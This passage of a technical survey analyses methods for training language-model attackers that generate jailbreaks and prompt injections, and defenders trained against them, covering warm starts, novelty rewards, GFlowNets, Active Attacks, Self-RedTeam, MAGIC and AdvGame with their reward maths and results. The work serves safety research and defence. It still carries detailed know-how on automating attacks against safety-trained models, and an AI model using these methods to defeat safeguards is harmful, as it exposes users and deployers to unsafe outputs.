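All three would then go through the same reinforcement learning, with the same instructions, target and judge. The two example sets should be the same size, and the harmless prompts should be plain enough to contain no tactics worth copying. The test goals should not appear in the examples or the later training.

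Comparing the first two versions would measure the value of format and role, and comparing the last two would measure what the attack examples add. Counting refusals and unparseable outputs separately would show how each gain arose. If the format-only attacker wrote perfect prompts about exercise but still refused harmful goals, its willingness to play the role would not have carried over.

Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples takes little compute, but generating them with a 405-billion-parameter model takes a lot. To make compute equal, the version without a warm start should get enough extra reinforcement learning to match the compute used for both steps. The report should list queries to the target separately, since these are often the scarcest resource.

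The experiment would also need several runs of each version with different random seeds. Suppose that the final success rate varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 5 points. With n runs per version, the standard error of the difference between two versions is

$$\mathrm{SE} = 5\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

Five runs give a standard error of 3.2 points. That is small enough to detect a gap of about nine points, like the one in *Jailbreak-R1*, but too large to show that format accounts for half of it. Twenty runs would reduce the standard error to 1.6 points, which should be small enough for both.

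The experiment is worth repeating with a model that often refuses and one that rarely does, and with both brief and detailed instructions. If detailed instructions provide much of the same benefit as a warm start, the gaps between the three versions should shrink when the attacker receives them. The researchers should also measure success throughout training, because an early lead from a warm start may later disappear. In that case, the warm start saves time and queries but doesn't produce a better attacker.

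## How does the starting point affect the variety of attacks found?

A better attacker should also find more kinds of weakness, but the success rate doesn't measure this because it counts every success, even when they all exploit the same weakness. Lee and colleagues trained an attacker with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, until 98% of its prompts succeeded against Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model. The prompts were nearly identical, and all of them failed against nine of ten other models. When Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned Gemma to refuse 1,024 of these prompts, the success rate of a more varied attacker fell only from 85% to 81%.

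### Measuring variety

Most papers use word overlap, as in Self-BLEU, or embedding distance. For N prompts with embeddings e₁ to e_N, embedding distance is one minus the average similarity between pairs:

$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \frac{e_i \cdot e_j}{\|e_i\|\,\|e_j\|}$$

Another approach sorts the prompts into categories, such as attack strategies or kinds of harm, and checks how evenly the attacker covers them. If p_k is the share of prompts in category k, the chance that two randomly drawn prompts come from different categories is

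$$C = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

This is 0 for an attacker that uses one strategy and 0.95 for one that uses 20 equally often. The table shows roughly how the measures would treat three pairs of prompts.

| Two prompts | Word overlap | Embedding distance | Different strategies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain request for exercise advice, and a paraphrase of it | Low | Small | No |
| One role-play script, used for exercise advice and then for a recipe | High | Fairly large | No |
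| A plain request for exercise advice, and a role-play with the same goal | Low | Fairly small | Yes |

If variety is measured by word overlap, a paraphrase counts as a new attack. Embedding distance mainly reflects the topic, so it can be small for a new tactic with an old goal and large for an old tactic with a new goal.

Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, found that prompts could be well spread by embedding distance and still fall mostly into one category of harm. One attacker's sample prompts were all about finding out where someone lives or is staying. They therefore calculated C over the 11 hazard categories of the classifier Llama Guard 2, plus a twelfth for prompts it labels harmless.

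Counting harmless prompts as a twelfth category is a weakness, because an attacker can raise its score by writing prompts that fail. If half its prompts are harmless and the rest all belong to one hazard category, C is 0.5. Prompts that repeat a tactic can also fall into different harm categories. Three of the six prompts that Yun and colleagues present as a varied sample ask whether some feeling or desire is wrong, and each counts towards a different category. Labelling prompts by strategy would reveal this repetition, although any unlisted tactic would be grouped under "other".

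Any measure of variety should cover only successful prompts, since useless prompts are easy to vary. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, one attacker had an embedding distance of 0.85 but no successes against a Llama 2 chat model. Hong and colleagues measured variety in random subsets of 100 successful prompts, so that an attacker with more successes had no built-in advantage.

### What a warm start adds and removes

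A warm start can widen the range of attacks a model writes at first. Without one, an assistant might write nearly all its injections for a red-team exercise as plain requests. Varied examples like those in *MAGIC* and *Jailbreak-R1* teach it other tactics.

But the same training lowers the probability of strategies that the examples leave out, and reinforcement learning then usually takes the warm-started model as the reference for its KL penalty. Suppose that every prompt using an omitted strategy N earns an average reward of R_N, and every other prompt earns R_O. In the exact solution given earlier, the odds of N are

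$$\frac{\pi^{*}(N)}{\pi^{*}(O)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(N)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(O)}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{R_N - R_O}{\beta}\right)$$

where O stands for all the other strategies together. Let R_N be 0.6 and R_O be 0.2, so N is three times as effective. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of N by about 55. If the reference model uses N in 1% of its prompts, the ideal attacker uses it in 36%. If the warm start has cut that 1% to one in a million, the ideal attacker uses N in about one prompt in 18,000, even though it is the best strategy available.

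Weakening the penalty only partly solves the problem. With β at 0.02, N would in theory dominate from either starting point, but after the warm start the attacker would write a million prompts, on average, before trying N once.

These figures are invented, and a real warm start might suppress an omitted strategy much less. How far a method for increasing variety can help depends partly on where its attacker starts:

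| Method | Starting model | Supervised phase | Source of variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity rewards (Hong and colleagues) | Pretrained GPT-2 | None described | A reward for prompts unlike earlier ones |
| GFlowNet (Lee and colleagues) | Pretrained GPT-2 | 200 steps on 3,003 harmful prompts | Sampling in proportion to reward |
| Separate goals (Beutel and colleagues) | In-house assistant without safety training | None described | Generated goals and a reward for new styles |
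| Active Attacks (Yun and colleagues) | Pretrained Qwen2.5-1.5B | 200 steps | A target that learns to resist known attacks |

None of these attackers started as a safety-trained assistant. Where there was a supervised phase, it was presumably meant mainly to teach a text predictor what an attack prompt looks like, rather than to overcome refusal.

### Rewarding novelty

Hong and colleagues kept the usual reward and KL penalty and added two kinds of term:

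$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[R(y) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) - \lambda_E \log \pi(x \mid z) + \sum_i \lambda_i B_i(x)\Big]$$

The term with λ_E rewards randomness. Each B_i is a novelty reward that falls as prompt x becomes more similar to the prompts the attacker has already written during training. One version measures similarity by word overlap and another by embeddings. A prompt that keeps working therefore receives less reward each time the attacker repeats it.

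The weights on the novelty rewards affect what the attacker learns. For example, suppose a success is worth 1 and the only novelty reward, weighted by λ, is minus the overlap with earlier prompts. If an exact repeat has an overlap of 1 and a fresh prompt 0.2, then with λ at 1 a fresh success earns 0.8, a repeated success 0 and a fresh failure −0.2, which is a sensible order. Once λ passes 1.25, a fresh failure earns more than a repeated success, and the attacker may learn to write prompts that are new but useless. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the weights need tuning and may depend on the model and task.

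The attacker trained with novelty rewards matched the success rate of ordinary reinforcement learning when it extended film reviews, and exceeded it when it wrote instructions. Its successful prompts were also generally more varied. Adding randomness alone slightly increased variety as measured by embedding distance, but not as measured by word overlap. A random attacker can keep returning to the same few prompts, whereas novelty rewards depend on a record of earlier prompts.

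The paper's result against a safety-trained target is less convincing. The attacker found 196 prompts that drew replies from Llama 2 that were classified as toxic, while 16 people trying by hand found none. But in one published example, the prompt asks what a child can do for a parent, and Llama 2 replies that the question makes no sense. The classifier gives this reply an 85% probability of being toxic, though it is unhelpful and hardly a safety failure. Lee and colleagues saw a related fault when the hate-speech classifier they used as the reward gave high scores to Llama 2's refusals.

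Later comparisons suggest that curiosity rewards are also unreliable. With Llama Guard as the judge, Lee and colleagues' version of the method found no successful attacks against Gemma-2b-it or Llama 2. In Yun and colleagues' tests, two of the four original targets resisted about a third of the method's prompts on average, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points over three runs. Two runs that nearly always succeeded and one that nearly always failed would give those figures, so the average isn't typical of any single run.

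### Sampling in proportion to reward

Lee and colleagues trained the attacker as a generative flow network (GFlowNet), which learns to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward. If the only two possible prompts earned rewards of 0.9 and 0.6, it should write them 60% and 40% of the time, whereas an attacker that only maximises reward would drop the lower-scoring one.

The reward for prompt x combines how harmful the target's responses are with how natural the prompt is:

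$$R(x) = h(x)^{1/\beta}\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)^{1/\gamma}$$

Here h(x) is the judge's probability that a response is harmful, averaged geometrically over five responses. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \big(\log Z + \log \pi(x) - \log R(x)\big)^2$$

where Z is a number learned along with the attacker. If the loss reaches zero for every prompt, π(x) equals R(x)/Z, which is the required proportion. The loss works for a prompt from any source, so the attacker can train again on good prompts from a stored collection instead of relying on its latest samples. This makes it less likely to forget an attack that it found early on.

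A GFlowNet can still concentrate on a few prompts if its settings magnify differences in reward too much. With β at 0.1, the value in the main experiments, h is raised to the tenth power, so a prompt with h at 0.9 is 58 times as likely as an equally natural one with h at 0.6. Differences in naturalness can have a far larger effect. Lee and colleagues describe two prompts with almost the same harm score but log-probabilities of −26 and −83 under the reference model. With γ at 1, the attacker should write the more natural one about 10²⁵ times as often.

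This reward has the same form as the exact solution for a KL penalty. The GFlowNet reduces the collapse caused by a model learning from its own latest samples, but the result still depends on the reference model. That model appears to be the GPT-2 already trained on 3,003 harmful prompts, so new prompts that resemble those receive a higher reward.

The last stage reduces this dependence on the starting point. Lee and colleagues collected the prompts that had passed a threshold for harm and a lenient one for naturalness, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the warm-started attacker on them. Every collected prompt has equal weight, so an unusual attack counts as much as a common one if the attacker found it. Success against Gemma-2b-it rose from 12% with the GFlowNet alone to 85%, and the same prompts succeeded 23% to 77% of the time against the ten other models.

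In the Llama 2 experiment, GFlowNet training took 42 hours and retraining took only two more. The retrained attacker succeeded 63% of the time. A tester can attack a new target by scoring the stored prompts against it and repeating only the retraining.

### Generating goals separately

Beutel and colleagues put much of the variety into the attacker's input. Each goal, whether brainstormed or derived from an existing dataset, comes with a simple example attack. These examples rarely work, but they vary because the goals do. The attacker is rewarded partly for staying close to its example. Like a KL penalty, this reward keeps the attacker near a starting point, but the starting point changes with every goal, which helps keep the attacks varied.

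An attacker can still use one tactic for every goal. Beutel and colleagues therefore have it make five attempts at each goal during training, with the earlier attempts in view, and reward each new one for differing from those before it. The reward for attempt T is based on

$$1 - \max_{t<T}\, \mathrm{sim}\big(\phi_{\text{style}}(p_t),\, \phi_{\text{style}}(p_T)\big)$$

where p_t is the prompt at attempt t and sim is cosine similarity. To get φ_style, they work out which directions in the embeddings distinguish the goals, then remove those directions from each prompt's embedding. What remains should mostly reflect style.

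A small example shows why this helps. Suppose two exercise injections have the embeddings (0.9, 0.44, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.44), where the first number represents the goal. Their similarity is high, about 0.81. Removing the goal leaves (0.44, 0) and (0, 0.44), which have a similarity of zero.

The total reward multiplies its parts, so an attacker can't make up for constant repetition with a high success rate. There is also a length penalty, because the attacker would otherwise add arbitrary text to make its prompts look different. The table gives averages over ten attempts per goal, with three training runs for each method.

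| Method | Success, injections | Style diversity, injections | Success, jailbreaks | Style diversity, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting without training | 2% | 0.78 | 1% | 0.67 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | – | – | 96% | 0.05 |
| Curiosity rewards | – | – | 69% | 0.21 |
| Separate goals, trained on single attempts | 32% | 0.56 | 89% | 0.31 |
| Five attempts, rewarded for any difference | 42% | 0.50 | 86% | 0.38 |
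| Five attempts, rewarded for new styles | 35% | 0.62 | 79% | 0.48 |

For jailbreaks, which here means getting the target to produce unsafe text, the gain in stylistic variety over ordinary reinforcement learning is large, but success is 17 points lower. For prompt injections, the runs varied so much that the differences among the last three rows may be due to chance. The style measure is also biased towards the last method, which trained on almost the same quantity. The prompts themselves provide some independent support. Beutel and colleagues report that the curiosity attacker's prompts looked fairly uniform to a human reader, and that the attacker trained on single attempts barely changed its injections from one attempt to the next.

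Separate goals help only if the attacker pursues them. In the jailbreak experiment, half the reward for success came from a general moderation classifier, and the attackers mostly learned to satisfy the classifier. They achieved the specific goal only 15% of the time with single attempts and 3% with five. The injection experiment didn't have this problem because success depended entirely on a question specific to the goal.

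### Retraining the target

These methods all change the attacker's reward or input but leave the target the same. Yun and colleagues argue that an attacker will keep returning to a fixed target's easiest weaknesses even when the attacker is trained to favour variety, so they remove those weaknesses as it finds them.

Yun and colleagues train their attacker as a GFlowNet for 1,000 steps. They then have the target write refusals to the successful prompts collected so far, and train it on those refusals. Next, they reset the attacker to its starting weights, clear its stored prompts, and train it for another 1,000 steps against the more resistant target. After 5,000 steps in total, they train a final attacker on the successful prompts from every round.

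Suppose role-play gets exercise advice into a summary 60% of the time, while presenting the advice as a travel tip works 20% of the time. The attacker will mostly use role-play. If retraining cuts role-play's success rate to 2%, the travel tip becomes the best option, and the attacker no longer needs a special reward to try it.

In one comparison, Yun and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on prompts from either their method, Active Attacks, or an ordinary GFlowNet, then tested each copy against the other attacker. Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against the copy trained on GFlowNet prompts, with a standard deviation of about 26 points over three runs. The GFlowNet succeeded 0.07% of the time against the copy trained on Active Attacks prompts. The abstract describes this as an improvement from 0.07% to 31.28%, or more than 400-fold, but the two rates come from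 different attackers and different targets, and the ratio is so large mainly because one rate is almost zero.

It is still good evidence that the new attacks cover most of what the GFlowNet found and much more. The sample prompts fell into six of the 11 hazard categories. The periodic retraining added only about 6% to the training time. But the success rate was somewhat lower, averaging 89% over the four original targets, compared with 97% for the GFlowNet.

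Resetting the attacker stops it from repeating old attacks, but each reset also returns it to its warm start. Retraining the target can make a rare strategy more rewarding than the common ones, but it doesn't help the attacker learn a strategy that the starting model almost never writes.

### When the warm start overlaps with the test

Warm-start examples can also make an attacker look better than it is. Let o be the share of test goals that also appear in the examples, and let s_seen and s_new be the attacker's success rates on those goals and on new ones. The measured rate is

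$$o\, s_{\text{seen}} + (1-o)\, s_{\text{new}}$$

If 40% of the test goals overlap with the training goals, and the attacker succeeds on 80% of those but only 30% of the new ones, the measured success rate is 50%. Removing exact duplicates isn't enough, because training on a paraphrase of a test goal helps the attacker nearly as much. Public collections also borrow from one another, so two with different names may share goals. A tester can use embeddings to find the closest training example to each test goal, then read the closest pairs.

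Lee and colleagues took their warm-start prompts from SafetyDataset and AdvBench. Copying these prompts can't explain the attacker's 85% success rate against Gemma, because an attacker trained only with the supervised phase succeeded 4% of the time in one of the paper's tables and 15% in another.

Overlap is more of a concern in the test of defences, because one of the test attackers wrote its prompts from examples in the same two collections. That attacker succeeded 1.7% of the time against the Gemma model fine-tuned on GFlowNet prompts and 17% of the time against the one fine-tuned on REINFORCE prompts. The comparison is reasonable because the GFlowNet and REINFORCE attackers had the same warm start, but attacks from an unrelated source may succeed against the GFlowNet-tuned model more than 1.7% of the time.

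Beutel and colleagues separated their training and test data more carefully. They trained on 4,664 injection goals and tested on 1,102 others. The injections were in web pages during training and in the output of software tools during testing. But both sets contain the same few types of goal, such as including a link or answering an unrelated question, so the split tests new goals of familiar types but not new strategies.

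### Holding out a strategy family

To test whether an attacker can find new strategies, a tester has to remove a whole family of strategies from the warm start. Splitting the examples at random leaves similar strategies in both the warm start and the test. If the warm start includes prompts in one cipher and the test uses another, the attacker has already learned the general idea of using a cipher. A family should therefore contain every strategy that relies on the same mechanism, such as all codes and ciphers or all forms of role-play.

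The tester should also remove examples that combine the family with something else, and check the attacker's instructions and any written reasoning in the examples for descriptions of the family. The test should also use new goals, because familiar ones could account for a good result.

After reinforcement learning, the tester samples prompts from the attacker, keeps the successful ones and counts how many use the held-out family. The sample should be large, because even if none of 10,000 independently sampled successes uses the family, its true share could be as high as about 0.03%. Repeating the experiment with a different family held out each time shows whether the result depends on one family being unusually hard to discover.

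The attacker may have learned the held-out family in pretraining, so the tester also needs a copy that goes through the same reinforcement learning without a warm start. If that copy uses the family in 1% of its successful attacks and the warm-started attacker almost never does, the warm start has probably narrowed the search. If both use the family equally often, the warm-start examples have not reduced its use. None of the four papers on increasing variety reports this comparison.

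## What changes when attacker and defender train together?

Most of the attackers described so far trained against a target that stayed fixed or that its developers retrained between rounds, as in MART and SEAS. In joint training, the attacker and the target, now called the defender, both learn during the same run, so the defender soon trains against tactics that work. The aim also differs, because developers mainly want the defender and use the attacker to generate its training data.

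Each round starts from a plain request, called a seed, which is either harmful or harmless. The attacker rewrites the seed, the defender responds to the rewritten version, and a judge scores the response. The defender earns reward for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and the attacker earns reward when the defender gets either wrong. The harmless seeds stop the defender from winning by refusing everything. For example, if the attacker rewrites a request for an exercise plan to look like a jailbreak and the defender refuses it, the attacker earns the reward.

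### One model in both roles

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, June 2025; revised version at ICML 2026) introduced Self-RedTeam, in which a single model plays both attacker and defender. The model gets different instructions for each role and reasons privately before it writes, so the defender never sees the attacker's plan. Using one set of weights takes less memory than using two. The model gets no supervised training for the attacker role beforehand.

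Sharing weights makes refusal a special difficulty. Training the defender raises the probability of a refusal after a harmful request, and the attacker's input contains such a request word for word. Let J_A be the attacker's expected reward, and let g_A and g_D be the gradients of the attacker's and the defender's expected rewards. A small step of size η that improves the defender changes the attacker's reward by about

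$$\Delta J_A \approx \eta\, g_A \cdot g_D$$

If the dot product of the two gradients is negative, a step that improves the defender makes the attacker worse, for example by making it start to refuse. But the model can also learn to tell the roles apart by their instructions, refusing as the defender and cooperating as the attacker. Finding out which of these happens requires measurement.

In the 2025 experiments, Liu and colleagues reduced the problem at the start by using a Llama assistant with its refusals removed. The ICML version adds runs from safety-trained Llama and Qwen assistants as released. The rewards also discourage attacker refusals. The attacker is scored on the outcome of the round, format and faithfulness. To count as faithful, the rewritten request must get the same label from a classifier, harmful or harmless, as the seed. The table shows the attacker's reward for a harmful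 seed if every component is worth one point and the classifier labels a refusal as harmless text.

| Attacker's output | Harm | Refusal | Format | Faithfulness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack that draws a harmful answer | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 4 |
| Attack that the defender refuses | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Attacker refusal in the correct format | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −2 |

An honest attempt that fails therefore scores better than a refusal.

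The third safeguard is to normalise advantages much as GRPO does, but separately for each role, using the mean and standard deviation of that role's outputs across the batch. Suppose the defender refuses 19 of 20 attacks. With the values above, the attacker averages 0.2 points and the defender, which also earns a point for format, averages 2.8. If both roles shared an average of 1.5, each failed attack would fall 1.5 points below it, and training would make almost everything the model writes as attacker less likely. With the attacker's own average as the baseline, a failed attack is only 0.2 points below and the single success is far above. Liu and colleagues found the separate calculation particularly important, though this explanation for its importance is an inference.

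Even so, the attacker sometimes refused harmful seeds. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the shared weights and call it "an emergent safety feature", because it makes the finished model harder to misuse as an attacker. They say that training separate models could also reduce the risk of misuse, but would take more compute. The refusals are a drawback for training, because the defender never trains against the attacks that the refused seeds would have produced.

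### More varied attacks

The 2025 version reports that joint training produced attacks 21.8% more diverse, by embedding similarity, than training against a fixed defender, while the ICML version gives 17.8%. Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort about 250 prompts from each attacker into 35 known tactics. The attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic, setting the request in a detailed narrative, for 86.3% of its prompts. The jointly trained attacker used its most common tactic for 29.8%.

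This fits the finding in *Active Attacks* that retraining the target leads an attacker to look for new weaknesses. But joint training raised diversity only 4.1% over the untrained model, from 0.832 to 0.866, so most of the gap probably comes from the other attacker losing diversity. The tactic counts also include all the sampled prompts, even those that failed or were written from harmless seeds.

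### Separate models

In the second phase of MAGIC, the attacker and defender have separate weights. Only the attacker goes through the warm start, and the defender begins as an ordinary assistant. Wen and colleagues then alternate between training the two, using 15,000 harmful and 15,000 harmless requests as seeds. They first freeze the attacker, have it write one prompt per seed, and train the defender with GRPO on a group of answers to each prompt. Then they freeze the defender and train the attacker on a group of prompts for each seed.

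With separate weights, the defender's training can't make the attacker refuse directly. The rewards still could. MAGIC's formula has no faithfulness term, and it decides whether the defender should have refused by looking at the seed, not at the rewritten prompt. Suppose the attacker is given a harmful seed and writes a polite refusal inside the correct markers. The defender replies harmlessly, which earns it a point for safety, but loses a point for not refusing. With those two weights at 1 and the format reward at 0.5, the attacker ends up with +0.5. A real attack earns +2.5 if it succeeds and −1.5 if the defender refuses it. If real attacks succeed with probability p, their average reward is

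$$2.5p - 1.5(1-p) = 4p - 1.5$$

which beats 0.5 only when p is above one half. Against a strong defender, an attacker would therefore do better by refusing, or by turning the harmful request into a harmless one. The finished MAGIC attacker still succeeded on 58% of harmful questions against the original Qwen model, so it can't have settled into refusing most of the time. A tester who copies this reward should add a faithfulness check anyway.

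AdvGame, the system in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (December 2025), also uses two models but updates them at the same time. A judge picks the better of two outputs, and both models train on the resulting pairs with versions of DPO. For a harmful seed, the defender should give safe information on a related subject, which the paper calls deflection, while the attacker tries to make it comply. For a harmless seed, the defender should comply, and the attacker tries to make it deflect.

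This makes AdvGame a non-zero-sum game, in which one player's gain need not equal the other's loss. If AdvGame simply rewarded the attacker for the defender's losses, the attacker could win by getting the defender to write gibberish, which is neither a good deflection nor a helpful answer. AdvGame gives the attacker no particular reward for gibberish, so the attacker has to make harmful requests look harmless, or harmless ones look harmful.

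The attacker in the Qwen experiments was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as released. The Llama experiments used a version of Llama with its refusals removed, because the safety-trained model would not write attacks. Refusals hinder training under the pairwise rule. A prompt that keeps the seed's meaning always beats one that doesn't, but if neither keeps it, as when both are refusals, the judge's preference is random. An attacker that refused 85% of the time at random would produce two refusals in 72% of pairs (0.85²) and learn nothing from them, and one that always refused would never start learning.

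The AdvGame attacker is also useful as a standalone red-teaming tool. With ten prompts per goal, the Qwen version succeeded on 55.6% of HarmBench goals against the original Qwen model. PAIR and TAP, two published methods that revise prompts based on the target's responses, succeeded on 45.0% and 48.8%. The AdvGame attacker succeeded on 11.3% against the defender it had trained with.

### Do shared weights hold the defender back?

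Wen and colleagues claim that sharing one model between attacker and defender "inevitably leads to gradient conflicts". Their evidence is that MAGIC's defender beat Self-RedTeam's. On WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised requests, harmful prompts succeeded 19.8% of the time against MAGIC and 44.2% against Self-RedTeam. But they never measured the gradients or trained a shared-weight version of MAGIC. The two systems also differ in the warm start, the learning algorithm and the judge used in training. MAGIC was trained on scores from Qwen3Guard, which also graded the test. For Llama, Wen and colleagues copied Self-RedTeam's results from its own paper, which used a different judge.

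With GPT-4o as the judge and attacks aimed at each defender individually, MAGIC still did better than Self-RedTeam, but by a smaller margin. TAP succeeded on 35.6% of goals against MAGIC's Qwen defender and 40.0% against Self-RedTeam's. PAIR succeeded on 25.3% and 31.9%, respectively.

Each paper also trained a Qwen2.5-7B defender with no attacker in the loop, so conflict between the two roles could not have affected either one. Harmful WildJailbreak prompts succeeded 12.7% of the time against the MAGIC version and 59.4% against the Self-RedTeam version. The evaluations differ somewhat, and MAGIC's version refused half of the disguised harmless requests, but such a large gap means the two training pipelines produce very different defenders for reasons unrelated to shared weights. In Self-RedTeam's tests, adding the attacker role to the same weights lowered the success rate from 59.4% to 31.8%.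 If the roles conflict, the harm was smaller than the benefit of training on fresh attacks.

AdvGame offers a closer test. One of its variants uses separate weights and the non-zero-sum game but keeps numerical scores and GRPO, which makes it the most similar to Self-RedTeam. The table gives the success rates of adversarial prompts against Qwen2.5-7B defenders. DAN is a set of prompts that tell the model to play an unrestricted character.

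| Defender | Weights | Judge's output in training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Shared | Labels | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |
| AdvGame with GRPO | Separate | Scores | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| AdvGame with DPO | Separate | Preferences | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |

Separate weights and the new game together came with a large improvement on WildJailbreak and small ones on HarmBench and DAN, where most of the gain came with the change to preferences and DPO. In other ablations, the DPO version's WildJailbreak rate rose from 8.5% to 30.8% when the judge scored answers one at a time, and to 49.5% when the models generated training data from their latest weights instead of a running average of recent ones.

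Conflicting gradients remain a plausible worry, and the attacker's refusals in Self-RedTeam are a sign of them, but no result isolates their effect on the defender. The AdvGame paper gives another reason to use separate models for attacker and defender: a model that can write harmful attacks when given the right instructions is unsafe to release as a defender. Liu and colleagues consider this risk minimal, partly because a developer can keep the attacker's instructions private. This offers little protection, since their own paper prints the instructions it used.

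### What the safety theorems promise

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own. Liu and colleagues prove that, at a Nash equilibrium of a simplified zero-sum game, the defender answers every prompt safely. They assume that the defender scores −1 for an unsafe answer and at least 0 for a safe one, and that a plain refusal always counts as safe. If some prompt drew an unsafe answer, the attacker could send it every time and hold the defender to −1. The defender could then do better by refusing everything, so the pair of strategies would not be an equilibrium.

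Wen and colleagues point out that this guarantee can fail when the defender's answers to a prompt vary. Suppose a prompt draws an unsafe answer 20% of the time, scoring −1, and a helpful answer otherwise, scoring 0.5. The average is 0.2, so the attacker may have no reason to send this prompt, and the defender then has no reason to fix its unsafe answers. Wen and colleagues use a stricter concept, subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender to give its best possible answer to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Under this equilibrium, if a safe fallback such as refusal always scores at least 0, every answer the defender might give does too.

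In both theorems, "safe" means safe according to the judge, so a harmful answer that the judge misses counts as safe. Neither theorem guarantees a useful defender, since a defender that refuses every prompt gives only safe answers.

The AdvGame paper shows that its game has exactly one equilibrium if the models can set the probability of each output independently. It doesn't prove that the defender is safe at that equilibrium, because the KL penalty keeps some probability on any answer the reference model might give, including harmful ones.

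Training need not reach any of these equilibria. A standard toy example has one player choose x to make the product xy small while the other chooses y to make it large. The equilibrium is at x = y = 0. If both take gradient steps of size η at the same time, then

$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = (1+\eta^2)\,(x_t^2 + y_t^2)$$

and they spiral away from it. If they take turns, they circle it without getting closer. Something similar could happen with language models: the attacker adopts role-play, the defender learns to refuse all role-play, the attacker switches to harmless role-play to exploit those refusals, and the defender relaxes again. A KL penalty can damp such cycles but doesn't guarantee an end to them in a real network.

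The proofs also assume conditions that the systems don't meet. The proof for Self-RedTeam changes the defender while the attacker stays the same, but the two share weights, so each update changes both. MAGIC's theorem requires the best answer to every possible prompt, but its defender trains only on prompts that its attacker writes. Wen and colleagues tested attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other and describe the game as settling into an equilibrium. That may only mean that this attacker had stopped finding new attacks. The automated method AutoDAN-Turbo still succeeded against the finished defender on 54.7% of goals, which shouldn't happen at the theorem's equilibrium unless the judges disagree a great deal.

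### Safety and usefulness of the defenders

Two groups tested the published Self-RedTeam model alongside their own. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B on WildJailbreak and AlpacaEval 2. In AlpacaEval 2, a language model compares the tested model's answers to ordinary requests with a GPT-4 model's answers.

| Tested by | Defender | Disguised harmful requests that succeeded | Disguised harmless requests answered | AlpacaEval 2 wins |
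|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Original | 70.1% | 99.2% | 33.7% |
| | Self-RedTeam | 44.2% | 98.0% | 34.3% |
| | MAGIC | 19.8% | 96.8% | 33.2% |
| AdvGame paper | Original | 69.6% | 100.0% | 29.9% |
| | Self-RedTeam | 41.1% | 98.4% | 28.6% |
| | AdvGame | 8.5% | 94.4% | 27.6% |

The groups used different judges but got similar figures for the two models they both tested, so the large safety gains are probably real. All three defenders refused harmless requests slightly more often than the original did.

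Other starting models lost more of their helpfulness. AdvGame's Llama defender answered 69.9% of the disguised harmless requests, down from 98.8%, a larger drop than the paper's phrase "slightly decreased compliance" suggests. MAGIC's 14-billion-parameter Qwen defender cut the success rate of harmful prompts on WildJailbreak from 58.3% to 7.6%, but its AlpacaEval score fell from 38.1% to 31.0%.

In Liu and colleagues' tests, Self-RedTeam's game alone lowered the Qwen model's score on AlpacaEval, which measures general usefulness, from 33.4% to 20.7%. Mixing in supervised training on 30,000 ordinary requests, which the starting model had answered itself, raised the score to 34.9%. But it also undid some of the safety gain, and harmful WildJailbreak prompts succeeded 48.9% of the time, up from 31.8%. The attacker role probably didn't cause the loss of usefulness, because a defender trained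 without it scored almost as low, at 22.9%.

Much of the improvement in these defenders might come from general reinforcement learning on safety, with or without a live opponent. The abstract of Liu and colleagues' 2025 version reports a 65.5% gain on WildJailbreak over defenders trained on fixed attacks. That figure matches the difference between a 69.5% attack success rate for a defender trained on fixed attacks and 24.0% for one trained with a live attacker, but only the second had the extra supervised training. When both had it, the rates were 43.2% and 24.0%, and the defender trained with a live attacker answered fewer disguised harmless requests (80.6%, compared with 89.4%). With the Qwen model, the same comparison gave attack success rates of 56.6% and 48.9% on WildJailbreak and almost no difference on HarmBench or DAN.

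Freezing the attacker's skill tests more directly whether the attacker needs to keep learning. In AdvGame, a defender trained against an attacker that learned only the output format failed on 16.6% of harmful WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 8.5% when the attacker also learned to attack. General usefulness was about the same. In MAGIC, the defender trained against a frozen attacker failed on fewer of those prompts than the one whose attacker kept learning (12.7% against 19.8%), but it also answered fewer plain harmless requests (81.2% against 94.5%).
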